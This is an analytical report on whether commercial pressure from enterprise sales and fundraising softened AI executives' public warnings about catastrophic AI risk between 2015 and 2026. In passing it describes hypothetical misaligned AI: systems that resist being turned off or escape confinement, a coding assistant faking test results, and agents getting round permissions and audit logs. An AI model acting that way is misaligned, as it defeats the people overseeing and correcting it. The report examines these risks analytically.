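# Commercial pressure and AI executives' softer talk of catastrophic risk

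## The 2023 warnings, the softer tone since, and how to test the commercial explanation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable publicly available AI systems. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and Dario Amodei leads, makes Claude. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In May 2023 all three men signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over the next two years some of them, Altman above all, spoke about that risk less often or in milder terms. Meanwhile, their companies were selling to large businesses and raising record sums from investors, and OpenAI was changing its legal form.

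The commercial explanation is that executives softened their warnings because customers, investors or a planned share sale made the warnings costly. This natural suspicion is harder to establish than it looks, partly because the softening did not last. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) records that in September 2026 Altman backed a call by Amodei to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

Most of the warnings concern loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual explanation of how this could happen is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The fear is about misalignment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people in every area, and superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds them. In a much weaker system, such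 as a chatbot that flatters people, misalignment is a nuisance.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that researchers have hypothesised outcomes from loss of control as severe as human extinction, but that loss of control need not end in catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have spread almost irreversibly for decades, and the internet still works. Researchers have so far only outlined how loss of control would lead to disaster. Misuse, such as using AI to design a pathogen, could also cause disaster while people remain fully in control of their AI systems. An executive can talk a great deal about misuse while saying little about loss of control, so a count of warnings that combines the two will miss a shift from one to the other.

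Softer messaging means public statements that mention catastrophic risk less often, less prominently or in milder words than the same speaker's earlier statements did. Altman's earlier statements were unusually stark.

### The warnings up to May 2023

In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone.

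He thought an indifferent system was more likely than an evil one to wipe people out, and that it would do so in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals can use resources that humans are already using. He pointed out that people who wash their hands bear the bacteria no ill will. He added two points that remain standard in the argument: programs often reach the goals their makers set in ways the makers did not predict, and survival helps achieve a great many goals. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a system would be dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or remote.

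That June, Altman said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* and thinks that what the founders said a decade ago is probably close to what they believed. That is a reasonable guess, at least for the blog post, because Altman had no AI product to sell when he wrote it.

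In early 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman wrote that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world" (quoted in *Fortune* by Shin, 2023). In the same sentence he also warned of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, so he raised both loss of control and misuse.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement with a long list of signatories. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put Altman and Hassabis among the lead signatories, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who founded modern deep learning. Amodei also signed. The statement's short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives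 warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to make it easier.

Some observers read the statement as good business from the day it appeared. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that Altman had stayed away from an earlier letter calling for a six-month pause in development, and that the new text proposed no pause or any other policy. Meyer thought this was a large part of its appeal, because the signatories could play up the power of their technology without giving up any freedom of action. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further and treats talk of extinction as a way to draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. It contrasts the AI industry with the nuclear industry,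 which has had real catastrophes and always played down its risks.

So a commercial reading of the loud warnings existed before anybody needed one for the quieter years.

### A milder tone, 2023 to 2025

The first sign of a softer tone came within six months, when Altman told an interviewer that he did not expect humanity to die out after all, and predicted the best world ever. He gave the interview, which Lovely quotes in Obsolete, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023.

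Altman gave a fuller statement in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether he was afraid of losing control of AGI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he answered, "That is not my top worry as I currently see things." He added that he had worried about it more at other times and might again. When Fridman brought up an AI that escapes its confinement and gets onto the internet, Altman called this a "theatrical risk". He said a large group of smart, well-meaning safety researchers had become stuck on that one problem without making much progress, and that their focus on it had crowded other serious risks out of the discussion.

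He ranked the danger lower but did not deny it. He also told Fridman that the problem was "super hard", that OpenAI had good people on it and that he was glad others worked on it too. Earlier in the conversation he had said that governments needed to set rules for AGI, and that he would put up with accusations of trying to capture the regulators. Still, "theatrical" is a loaded word, and a danger he had ranked above all others in 2015 was now somewhere down his list.

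In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff towards superintelligence had begun and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". The essay never uses the word "extinction". But the first step in what he called the best path forward was to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The second step was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

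The clearest difference from 2015 is Altman's example of misaligned AI. He now used social media feeds, which keep people scrolling against their own longer-term wishes, whereas ten years earlier he had used bacteria under a tap. Both examples fit the concept, but only the bacteria example is frightening. Sympathetic and hostile readers alike saw an attempt to reassure. Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treated the essay as a serious piece meant to persuade as well as inform. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

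A month later Altman spent an hour and a half with the comedian Theo Von, whose podcast reaches a very large general audience. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’*, reports that Von asked about slowing down, and that Altman replied by describing a race in which somebody else would move if OpenAI did not. They talked about jobs, purpose and privacy. Altman expected people to go on feeling like "the main characters" of their own story. Lichtenberg observed that neither man took up the possibility of AI pushing humans into supporting roles, although many prominent people warn that it could endanger human life. (*Fortune* used generative AI for a first draft of the article and had an editor check it, so its account of what went unmentioned in so long a conversation deserves a little caution.)

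The record would show a fairly smooth decline without Altman's remarks to a room full of bankers on 22 July, two days before Lichtenberg's article. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records him telling the audience that Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York were major partners and that financial institutions had turned out to be some of OpenAI's biggest early business customers. Rob Blackwell of IntraFi, a financial services company, then mentioned decades of science fiction in which AI kills everyone, and asked what kept Altman up at night.

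Altman gave three answers. Misuse worried him most: an adversary might get superintelligence first and use it to build a bioweapon or take down the power grid. The second was "loss of control incidents", in which an AI does not want to be turned off. These worried him less, but he said they would be "a very grave concern" if they happened. The third could occur without any person or AI intending harm. Models might become so capable and so embedded that a president could do no better than follow their advice without understanding it, and society would drift wherever the advice led.

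Altman described loss of control in plain words to these corporate buyers, whose discomfort is supposed to have silenced him. He may have done so because Blackwell asked. Fridman had also asked, sixteen months earlier, and the ranking of dangers Altman gave him is consistent with the one he gave the bankers. What he volunteers seems to have changed most between 2015 and 2025. His essays, where he chooses the subject, went from mentioning extinction in the opening sentence to not mentioning it at all. When asked directly, he still conceded the danger and ranked it below others.

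In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI and grades companies on their safety practices, wrote that Altman "appears to have tempered his warnings". It contrasted his earlier phrase "lights out for all of us" with the manageable singularity he described in his 2025 essay. The institute is not neutral, because it wants executives to speak up about extinction, but its reading of Altman's essays is right. The softening it found was more in Altman's own statements than in OpenAI's, since it also quoted a November 2025 company post that called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic".

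Observers disagree about whether the industry as a whole softened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's leaders raised extreme risks regularly and without prompting, and that Hassabis did so in interviews, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Lovely, writing in Obsolete in December 2024, thought that even Amodei had changed his emphasis. Lovely cited "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of some 14,000 words on how well AI could turn out, which Amodei wrote partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Other technology executives had not given such warnings in the first place. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was already calling fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016.

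Casey Newton disagrees even about Altman. In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, from April 2026, Newton wrote that Altman had "consistently talked about the risks" of AI, and cited a 2025 podcast in which Altman compared the work to the Manhattan Project. (Newton discloses in the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because "the risks" is a broad phrase and an executive can keep talking about risks without mentioning extinction. But Newton, Lovely and the institute all rely on selected quotations. None of them counted how often each executive raised the subject each year, so the size of any general decline is a guess.

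### One warning, several audiences

Altman said different things to the bankers and to Von's listeners in the same week, but anyone could look up both conversations afterwards. A public warning about extinction reaches people who want different things from it: legislators considering new rules, researchers choosing an employer, companies choosing a supplier and investors valuing shares.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how this affects a speaker's credibility. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that take no money or effort to make, bind nobody and are hard to check. In the model, a speaker knows whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, but two listeners, Q and R, do not. Each listener must choose between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state.

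The speaker's payoff depends on what the two listeners, Q and R, do. If Q chooses the action that fits the true state, the speaker gets v₁ from Q in state 1 and v₂ in state 2. The speaker likewise gets w₁ or w₂ from R, and gets zero from a listener who chooses wrongly. Any of the four payoffs can be negative, in which case the speaker would rather that listener chose wrongly in that state.

In private with Q, the speaker has no reason to lie as long as neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative. With R the same goes for w₁ and w₂. In public both listeners hear the same words, so the payoffs add up, and honest talk is possible when

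v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

If either sum is negative, the speaker would lie in that state. The listeners can work this out, so they ignore what the speaker says in both states.

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a firm that speaks to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its market. Alone with the rival, the firm would always say whatever keeps the rival out, so the rival has no reason to believe it. They assume the firm can be honest alone with investors. Suppose the truth would attract the rival, and honesty gains the firm 2 with investors but loses it 1 with the rival. The firm comes out ahead by 1, so it tells the truth in public, and the rival learns something it could never have learned in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this discipline. If the rival's entry would instead lose the firm 3, honesty would leave it behind by 1. In this case, which they call subversion,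 the firm is no longer honest in public, and investors lose information they could have had in private.

A speaker may also prefer to reveal nothing. Say a boss has one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay as long as they have a decent chance of getting it. Naming the winner would drive the other away, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing. The parallel with AI companies is loose, but softer messaging consists largely of omission, and a chief executive who wants to keep both worried researchers and nervous customers has a similar reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

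In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second listener changed communication between the speaker and the original listener.

The model's uncomfortable result for AI executives is subversion. If one audience's reaction matters enough to an executive, nobody, including policymakers, can learn what the executive believes from public talk about risk. Farrell and Gibbons acknowledge that the model leaves out reputation, and Altman's record of past statements gives him a reputation to consider. The model also addresses whether listeners can believe a speaker, not how alarming the speaker chooses to be.

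A cruder sum, with invented numbers, is enough for that. Suppose that a warning about loss of control is worth +3 to an executive with policymakers and recruits, who like candour, and −1 with corporate buyers, who would rather not hear that the product may be dangerous. The total is +2, so the executive gives the warning. The business then grows until buyers matter five times as much. Their −1 becomes −5, the total falls to −2, and the executive stops giving the warning, although the executive's beliefs have not changed. Now add investors who take danger as proof of power, with whom the warning is worth +4. The total returns to +2, and the executive gives the warning again. More generally, if k is the weight of the buyers and i is what the warning is worth with investors, the executive benefits from warning whenever 3 + i is greater than k.

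Commercial pressure can therefore mute a warning or amplify it, depending on k and i, and people have made both claims about the same companies. Meyer suspected in 2023 that extinction talk advertised the product. Lovely replied in Obsolete that if AI companies had ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, they no longer did, which amounts to saying that i had dropped to about zero. Each could be right about his own moment. But because commercial pressure fits loud and quiet warnings equally well, it explains neither, at least until someone specifies which audience mattered at the time and what it wanted to hear.

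### Five tests for the commercial explanation

Timing is the easiest test to apply and probably the weakest. If commercial pressure caused a change of tone, the change should come reasonably soon after the pressure. But OpenAI was selling, fundraising or restructuring for nearly the whole period from 2023 to 2025, so almost any statement Altman made falls close to some deal, and timing can rarely do much to confirm the explanation. It can still rule the explanation out in cases where the softer words came first.

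To know which way commercial pressure pushed, we need evidence of whether these particular customers or investors disliked hearing about catastrophe or took it as a sign of quality. If they rewarded warnings, an executive who went quiet was acting against commercial interest, and something else must explain the change. The bankers of July 2025 are a small example of how easy it is to assume the answer.

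The most conclusive evidence would be an email, memo or sworn statement that connects an executive's choice of words to a sale or a share price. Such evidence is scarce, and some of it comes from people with a grievance or a competing company, which makes it weaker but still useful.

Anthropic is a rough control for OpenAI because it sells to the same kinds of business and raises money from the same kinds of investor. If commercial pressure alone were enough to quiet executives, Amodei should have gone about as quiet as Altman, but the Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that he had not. The control is imperfect because a company can use caution as a selling point, and commercial pressure then pushes its chief executive to talk more about risk.

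The last test is whether rival explanations fit the facts equally well. Four of them come up repeatedly.

- Changed beliefs: Altman may simply have come to think loss of control less likely, or less urgent, as he watched how the models developed, a possibility Lovely allows for in Obsolete.
- Politics: he urged senators to adopt federal licensing and outside audits in 2023 and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, a reversal in the Future of Life Institute's record that may owe as much to the mood in Washington as to any customer.
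- Public backlash: executives may fear frightening an already hostile public, and after an attack on his house in April 2026 Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", as Platformer reported.
- The 2023 OpenAI board crisis: the board fired Altman and then took him back within days, an episode he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast as the most painful of his professional life, and it may have cooled him towards the people who worried most about AI.

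The timing counts against the board crisis as an explanation for the softer tone, because Altman had already said, shortly before the board fired him, that he did not expect humanity to go extinct.

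## Selling AI to companies: how OpenAI and Anthropic pitch safety

A company that buys AI for its staff has a reason to dislike talk of catastrophe. Its legal or security department has to approve the purchase, which is harder when the supplier's chief executive warns that the technology might escape human control. If many buyers react this way, the pressure on AI executives to soften their warnings should have risen with enterprise sales (sales to companies and other organisations).

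### How much business customers matter

The usual measure of growth is run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is higher than its actual revenue over the last twelve months.

Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and over $5 billion that August. It was $9 billion by the end of the year and $47 billion by late May 2026. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes this jump mainly to adoption by large organisations and to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The latest figure, from a regulatory filing, is about $81 billion on 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Actual revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026,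 *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

Most of this money comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June and counted more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year. By October, 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), which cites Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

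OpenAI came to business customers with a chatbot that hundreds of millions of individuals already used. Parameter reported that businesses supplied 40% of its revenue in April 2026 and that the company expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. They had done so by November, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that businesses and consumers each brought in half. She also said that third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% from the previous quarter, to $10 billion, and that enterprise revenue had doubled over the same three months. Eastmoney's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) is based on the interview.

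If businesses supplied half of OpenAI's $10 billion, its enterprise revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion in one quarter. Total revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so businesses would have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the growth. Anthropic still sells far more to businesses. If its 80% share held through the summer, its enterprise revenue for the same quarter was about $13 billion.

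Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's data covers only its own clients' purchases, but 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, also writes that OpenAI trailed Anthropic in enterprise AI in the first half of 2026, a period that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called very hard for the company.

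These figures don't fit the commercial explanation well. Altman's tone softened between 2023 and 2025, yet consumers still supplied most of OpenAI's revenue as late as April 2026. Amodei kept warning about catastrophic risk even though Anthropic depended far more on corporate customers. Executives may also adjust their tone for customers they hope to win, and Altman was certainly courting banks by July 2025. But that possibility is hard to test, because almost every company wants more large customers.

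### The Dresser memo

On 12 April 2026, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, sent staff a strategy memo, much of it about distribution. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), Dresser wrote that the partnership with Microsoft, an early investor, had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many enterprises, that meant Bedrock, an Amazon service through which companies use models from all the major developers. Dresser called demand through OpenAI's new Amazon partnership "frankly staggering".

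Dresser then wrote in the memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI. Dresser predicted that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time" and described that message as building powerful systems, adding the right safeguards, widening access and helping people do more.

In the memo, Dresser also accused Anthropic of failing to buy enough computing capacity and of inflating its revenue run rate by $8 billion. The second accusation concerns a difference in accounting, which Platformer explained at the time. If a customer paid $100 to use a model through a cloud company that kept $20, to use invented figures, Anthropic would report the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost. OpenAI, in its arrangement with Microsoft, would report only its own $80. US accounting rules allow either method, depending on whether the AI company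 or the cloud company counts as the main seller, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts differ.

The $8 billion figure is doubtful. An anonymous source had given Semafor the same number a week earlier, and Semafor described it as the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate by counting the full price. Nobody outside Anthropic knew whether the gap in its accounts was the same size. But the figure mattered because subtracting it from Anthropic's last reported run rate of $30 billion would have put OpenAI, which had last reported $25 billion, back in front.

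So Dresser wrote the line about fear while rallying a sales force that had just fallen behind. In a memo about winning business customers, Dresser contrasted a frightening story with a cheerful one and predicted that the cheerful one would win. The memo shows that OpenAI's revenue chief regarded tone as something to compete on, and few documents connect the way an AI company talks to its sales so directly.

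The memo is much weaker evidence about Altman. He had dismissed an escaping AI as a "theatrical risk" in March 2024, two years before the memo and before Dresser held the job. Axios and Platformer quoted nothing from the memo about how Altman should speak or why he had changed his emphasis. If OpenAI had a rule that spring about staying positive, Altman was not following it. Two days before the memo, after the attack on his house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

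The memo is also poor evidence of what buyers wanted. Dresser believed, or wanted the staff to believe, that customers would come to prefer the positive message. But in April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in Ramp's count despite its more fearful message.

In a post that Platformer quoted, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, asked OpenAI's leaders to "stop caricaturing Anthropic" and rejected the memo's description of the company's story almost word for word. He said Dresser, whom he did not know, was probably sincere, but he worried that such talk "encourages tribalism at a time when safety cooperation is urgently needed".

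He offered little argument for this, and there is some truth in Dresser's description. Three months earlier, Amodei had published a long essay on the risks of AI in which he wrote that "humanity needs to wake up". But little in the way Anthropic addresses its customers suggests a company built on fear.

### What large companies say about AI risk in writing

Dresser's memo relies on a guess about what corporations like to hear. Corporations' own publications about AI are a useful check on that guess, since large companies are the buyers in this market and a few are also sellers.

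Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, collected such documents systematically. The group, based mainly at MIT FutureTech, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and added 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. It searched each company's website, retrieved its latest annual report and used AI agents to look for anything missed. In June 2026 it emailed the companies to invite corrections; 173 emails arrived and 16 companies answered. The group collected 539 documents, including 223 annual reports. The rest were mainly sustainability reports, statements of AI principles and corporate policies.

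The researchers then looked for 24 kinds of AI risk from a catalogue that MIT maintains. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't describe doing anything about it. This standard was easy to meet, because a single clear passage was enough.

A keyword search with 165 terms found 7,085 passages. A language model, GPT-5.2, then labeled each passage by whether it acknowledged any AI risk and, if so, which of the 24 risks. To check the labels, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The model's labels matched the human coders' more closely than the coders' labels matched one another's on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Agreement on which risk it was was lower, both between the model and the human coders and among the coders themselves, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat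 blurred. A human reviewer examined the evidence and made the final decision for every company and every risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the researchers estimate 62% (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The estimate counts each randomly drawn company nine times because it represents nine companies of its size. The companies mostly acknowledged familiar risks, as this selection from Saeri and colleagues' results shows.

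| Risk | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% |
| Capability and robustness (unreliable performance) | 18% | 3.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
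| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0.0% |

Saeri and colleagues compared these rates with the judgements of 272 experts, who had estimated in an earlier survey how much harm each risk might do by 2030. They found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it (Spearman's rho = −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the risk of developers racing each other at the expense of safety, which the experts ranked among the five most severe. Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it, by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point scale.

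The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, acknowledged more risks than any other group, averaging 8.1 against 2.9 for all 100 companies. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. Because the group is small, one more company would have changed either percentage by almost eight points.

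Of the 100 largest listed companies, 2% acknowledged misalignment, so those two developers were the only ones that did. The 0.2% estimate for the larger group implies that none of the 100 randomly drawn companies did either.

Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on the public. Discrimination fits this pattern well, because a bank whose lending model treats applicants unfairly can expect lawsuits. Misalignment on the scale Altman described in 2015 would ruin everybody, so no single company has much reason to put it in an annual report. Another, more innocent explanation is that a company using AI, such as a supermarket with a chatbot, may reasonably think misalignment is its supplier's problem.

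The study cannot show that anyone softened their language, because it covers only one point in time. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that matter most here, because both were privately held when the researchers drew the sample. Even if the companies had been included, most statements by Altman and Amodei would not have been, because the researchers left out product announcements and any interviews or speeches that a company had not published as its official position. The study does describe how the large corporations that AI executives sell to write about AI. An executive who adopts these customers' way of writing about AI will stop mentioning misalignment without being asked to.

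The catalogue draws a distinction relevant to how AI companies sell, between misalignment and "capability and robustness", its category for AI that fails to perform reliably. Nine times as many of the largest companies acknowledged unreliable performance as acknowledged misalignment. But an AI agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a customer database could fit either category, depending on how the company describes it.

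### Safety as reliability at Anthropic

Anthropic uses that overlap in its sales pitch. When it announced a funding round in September 2025, it credited its growth partly to its focus on safety and to its alignment and interpretability research, which, it wrote, "underpin the performance and reliability of our models". Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, and fear of an AI that deceives its makers did much to motivate both fields. The announcement instead presents them as reasons the product works, and follows this with a sentence about businesses trusting Claude with hard problems.

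Selling safety as a business benefit makes sense. A programming assistant that fakes a test result to finish its task is slightly misaligned, and it also costs its owner money. Research that makes this rarer helps customers now and may help with more dangerous systems later. A company can sell fixes for faults like these without exaggerating, and buyers can check whether the fixes work.

Commercial interest and safety overlap only where buyers can see a model's faults. Two models might behave equally well at work, one because it shares its users' aims and the other only for as long as people can correct it. A customer would pay the same for both, because nothing in the customer's experience would reveal that only the second could lead to a loss of control. Customers therefore reward the safety work they experience as reliability, and a developer has to fund the rest out of conviction or because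 a regulator insists.

This report earlier counted corporate buyers as a reason for executives not to warn about catastrophic risk. If buyers instead take talk of safety as a sign of a careful supplier, they give executives a reason to warn, and Anthropic's combination of large corporate sales and loud warnings would no longer be puzzling. But buyers reward claims about reliability, while Amodei's essays are about catastrophic risk. The essays may help by making Anthropic's claims about reliability more believable, since a supplier that worries publicly about catastrophe has presumably also considered more ordinary risks, such as leaked customer data.

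OpenAI has moved towards the same language. In the memo, Dresser said the Amazon partnership would help the company develop "systems that can operate reliably over time and across complex business processes". Amazon had also become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, which Axios described as a platform for managing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

A company that manages AI agents faces the problem of loss of control on a small scale. If it gives agents access to its payroll system, for example, it has to worry about what they will do there and whether its staff can stop them. Business software has long had tools for both concerns. Permissions limit what an agent can open or change, and monitoring alerts staff when it does something unexpected. An audit log records each step, so that staff can trace a mistake, reverse it and find out who authorised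 the agent.

A buyer can put all of this in a contract, but cannot do that with the risk of extinction. Permissions and logs, however, protect a company only as long as the agent cannot get round them and does not try. The warnings of 2015 and 2023 were about systems that could get round such controls or would try to. Altman made this distinction when he told the bankers in July 2025 about an AI that does not want to be turned off. A customer who has bought good permissions and logs may conclude that the supplier has solved the control problem, and the supplier has little commercial reason to say that it has solved only the easier part.

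Anthropic may also be starting to soften its talk of catastrophic risk, though it warns more than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company's prospectus treated alignment issues mostly as "prosaic" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

### What buyers respond to

The available evidence on why customers buy AI is mostly about ability and price. If safety sells, it should also appear among the reasons they give. Patience named a programming tool as a main source of Anthropic's growth, and Friar said that OpenAI's growth came from coding, cybersecurity products and assistants for companies. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

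Customers also complain about cost. In June 2026 Axios reported a consultant's story of a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential", a word the AI industry usually uses for catastrophic risks from AI itself.

Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's slower third quarter supports the same conclusion. He blamed several Claude models that users disliked, another model's rules on keeping customers' data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He did not mention the company's tone on risk. Safety could still strongly influence purchases while rarely being given as the reason for them. A bank, for example, might refuse to consider any supplier it thinks careless and then choose among the others on price.

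Alarm about a product can also show buyers what it can do. In April 2026, the week before Dresser's memo, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security holes in decades-old software. Platformer called this ability "unsettling" and reported that US officials were urging Wall Street banks to test the model on their own systems, while British regulators hurried to assess the danger. The ability that made Mythos frightening to banks also gave them a reason to want access to it.

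In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, with its "positive message", grew by nearly 50%, while Anthropic, whose story Dresser said was built on fear, grew by 45% from a larger base. This is a crude comparison that can't isolate the effect of tone, because the companies differed in too many other ways, but Anthropic's growth suggests that corporate buyers were not punishing warnings heavily.

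## Raising private money: funding rounds and public warnings, 2024 to 2026

Customers pay for only part of what AI companies spend. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its commitments for chips and data centres had passed $665 billion by July, according to a report in The Information cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Until revenue catches up, investors and lenders have to cover the difference, including venture capital firms, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, the industry's own chip and cloud suppliers, Gulf state funds and large banks.

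Investors and customers care about warnings for different reasons. A bank that buys Claude for its staff wants software that works this year, while an investor buys a share of whatever Anthropic becomes. A claim that AI could outgrow human control might therefore put off the bank but attract the investor.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic raised

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to selected investors at a price that implies a value for the whole company. Companies quote that value either before the new money arrives (pre-money) or after (post-money). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. When the round closed on 31 March, it had grown to $122 billion, and OpenAI (2026) gave a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The difference between the two valuations is the $122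 billion raised, so the price had not changed, although a reader comparing the headlines might think OpenAI's value had risen by that amount in a month.

In all their 2026 announcements, including those for Anthropic's February round (Anthropic, 2026) and May round (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies state which kind of valuation they use. For earlier rounds, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives OpenAI's post-money figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* and AI-Radar give Anthropic's valuations for March and September 2025.

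| Date | Company | New money | Value before | Value after | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $150.4bn | $157bn | Thrive Capital |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5bn | $58bn | $61.5bn | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $260bn | $300bn | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $170bn | $183bn | ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $350bn | $380bn | GIC, Coatue |
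| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $730bn | $852bn | SoftBank, with a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and T. Rowe Price |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $900bn | $965bn | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15bn so far | unclear | about $1.25tn | not named |

The last row is uncertain. Deutscher reported $11 billion on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more to come. Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. Neither says whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but this makes little difference here because $15 billion is about 1% of the total.

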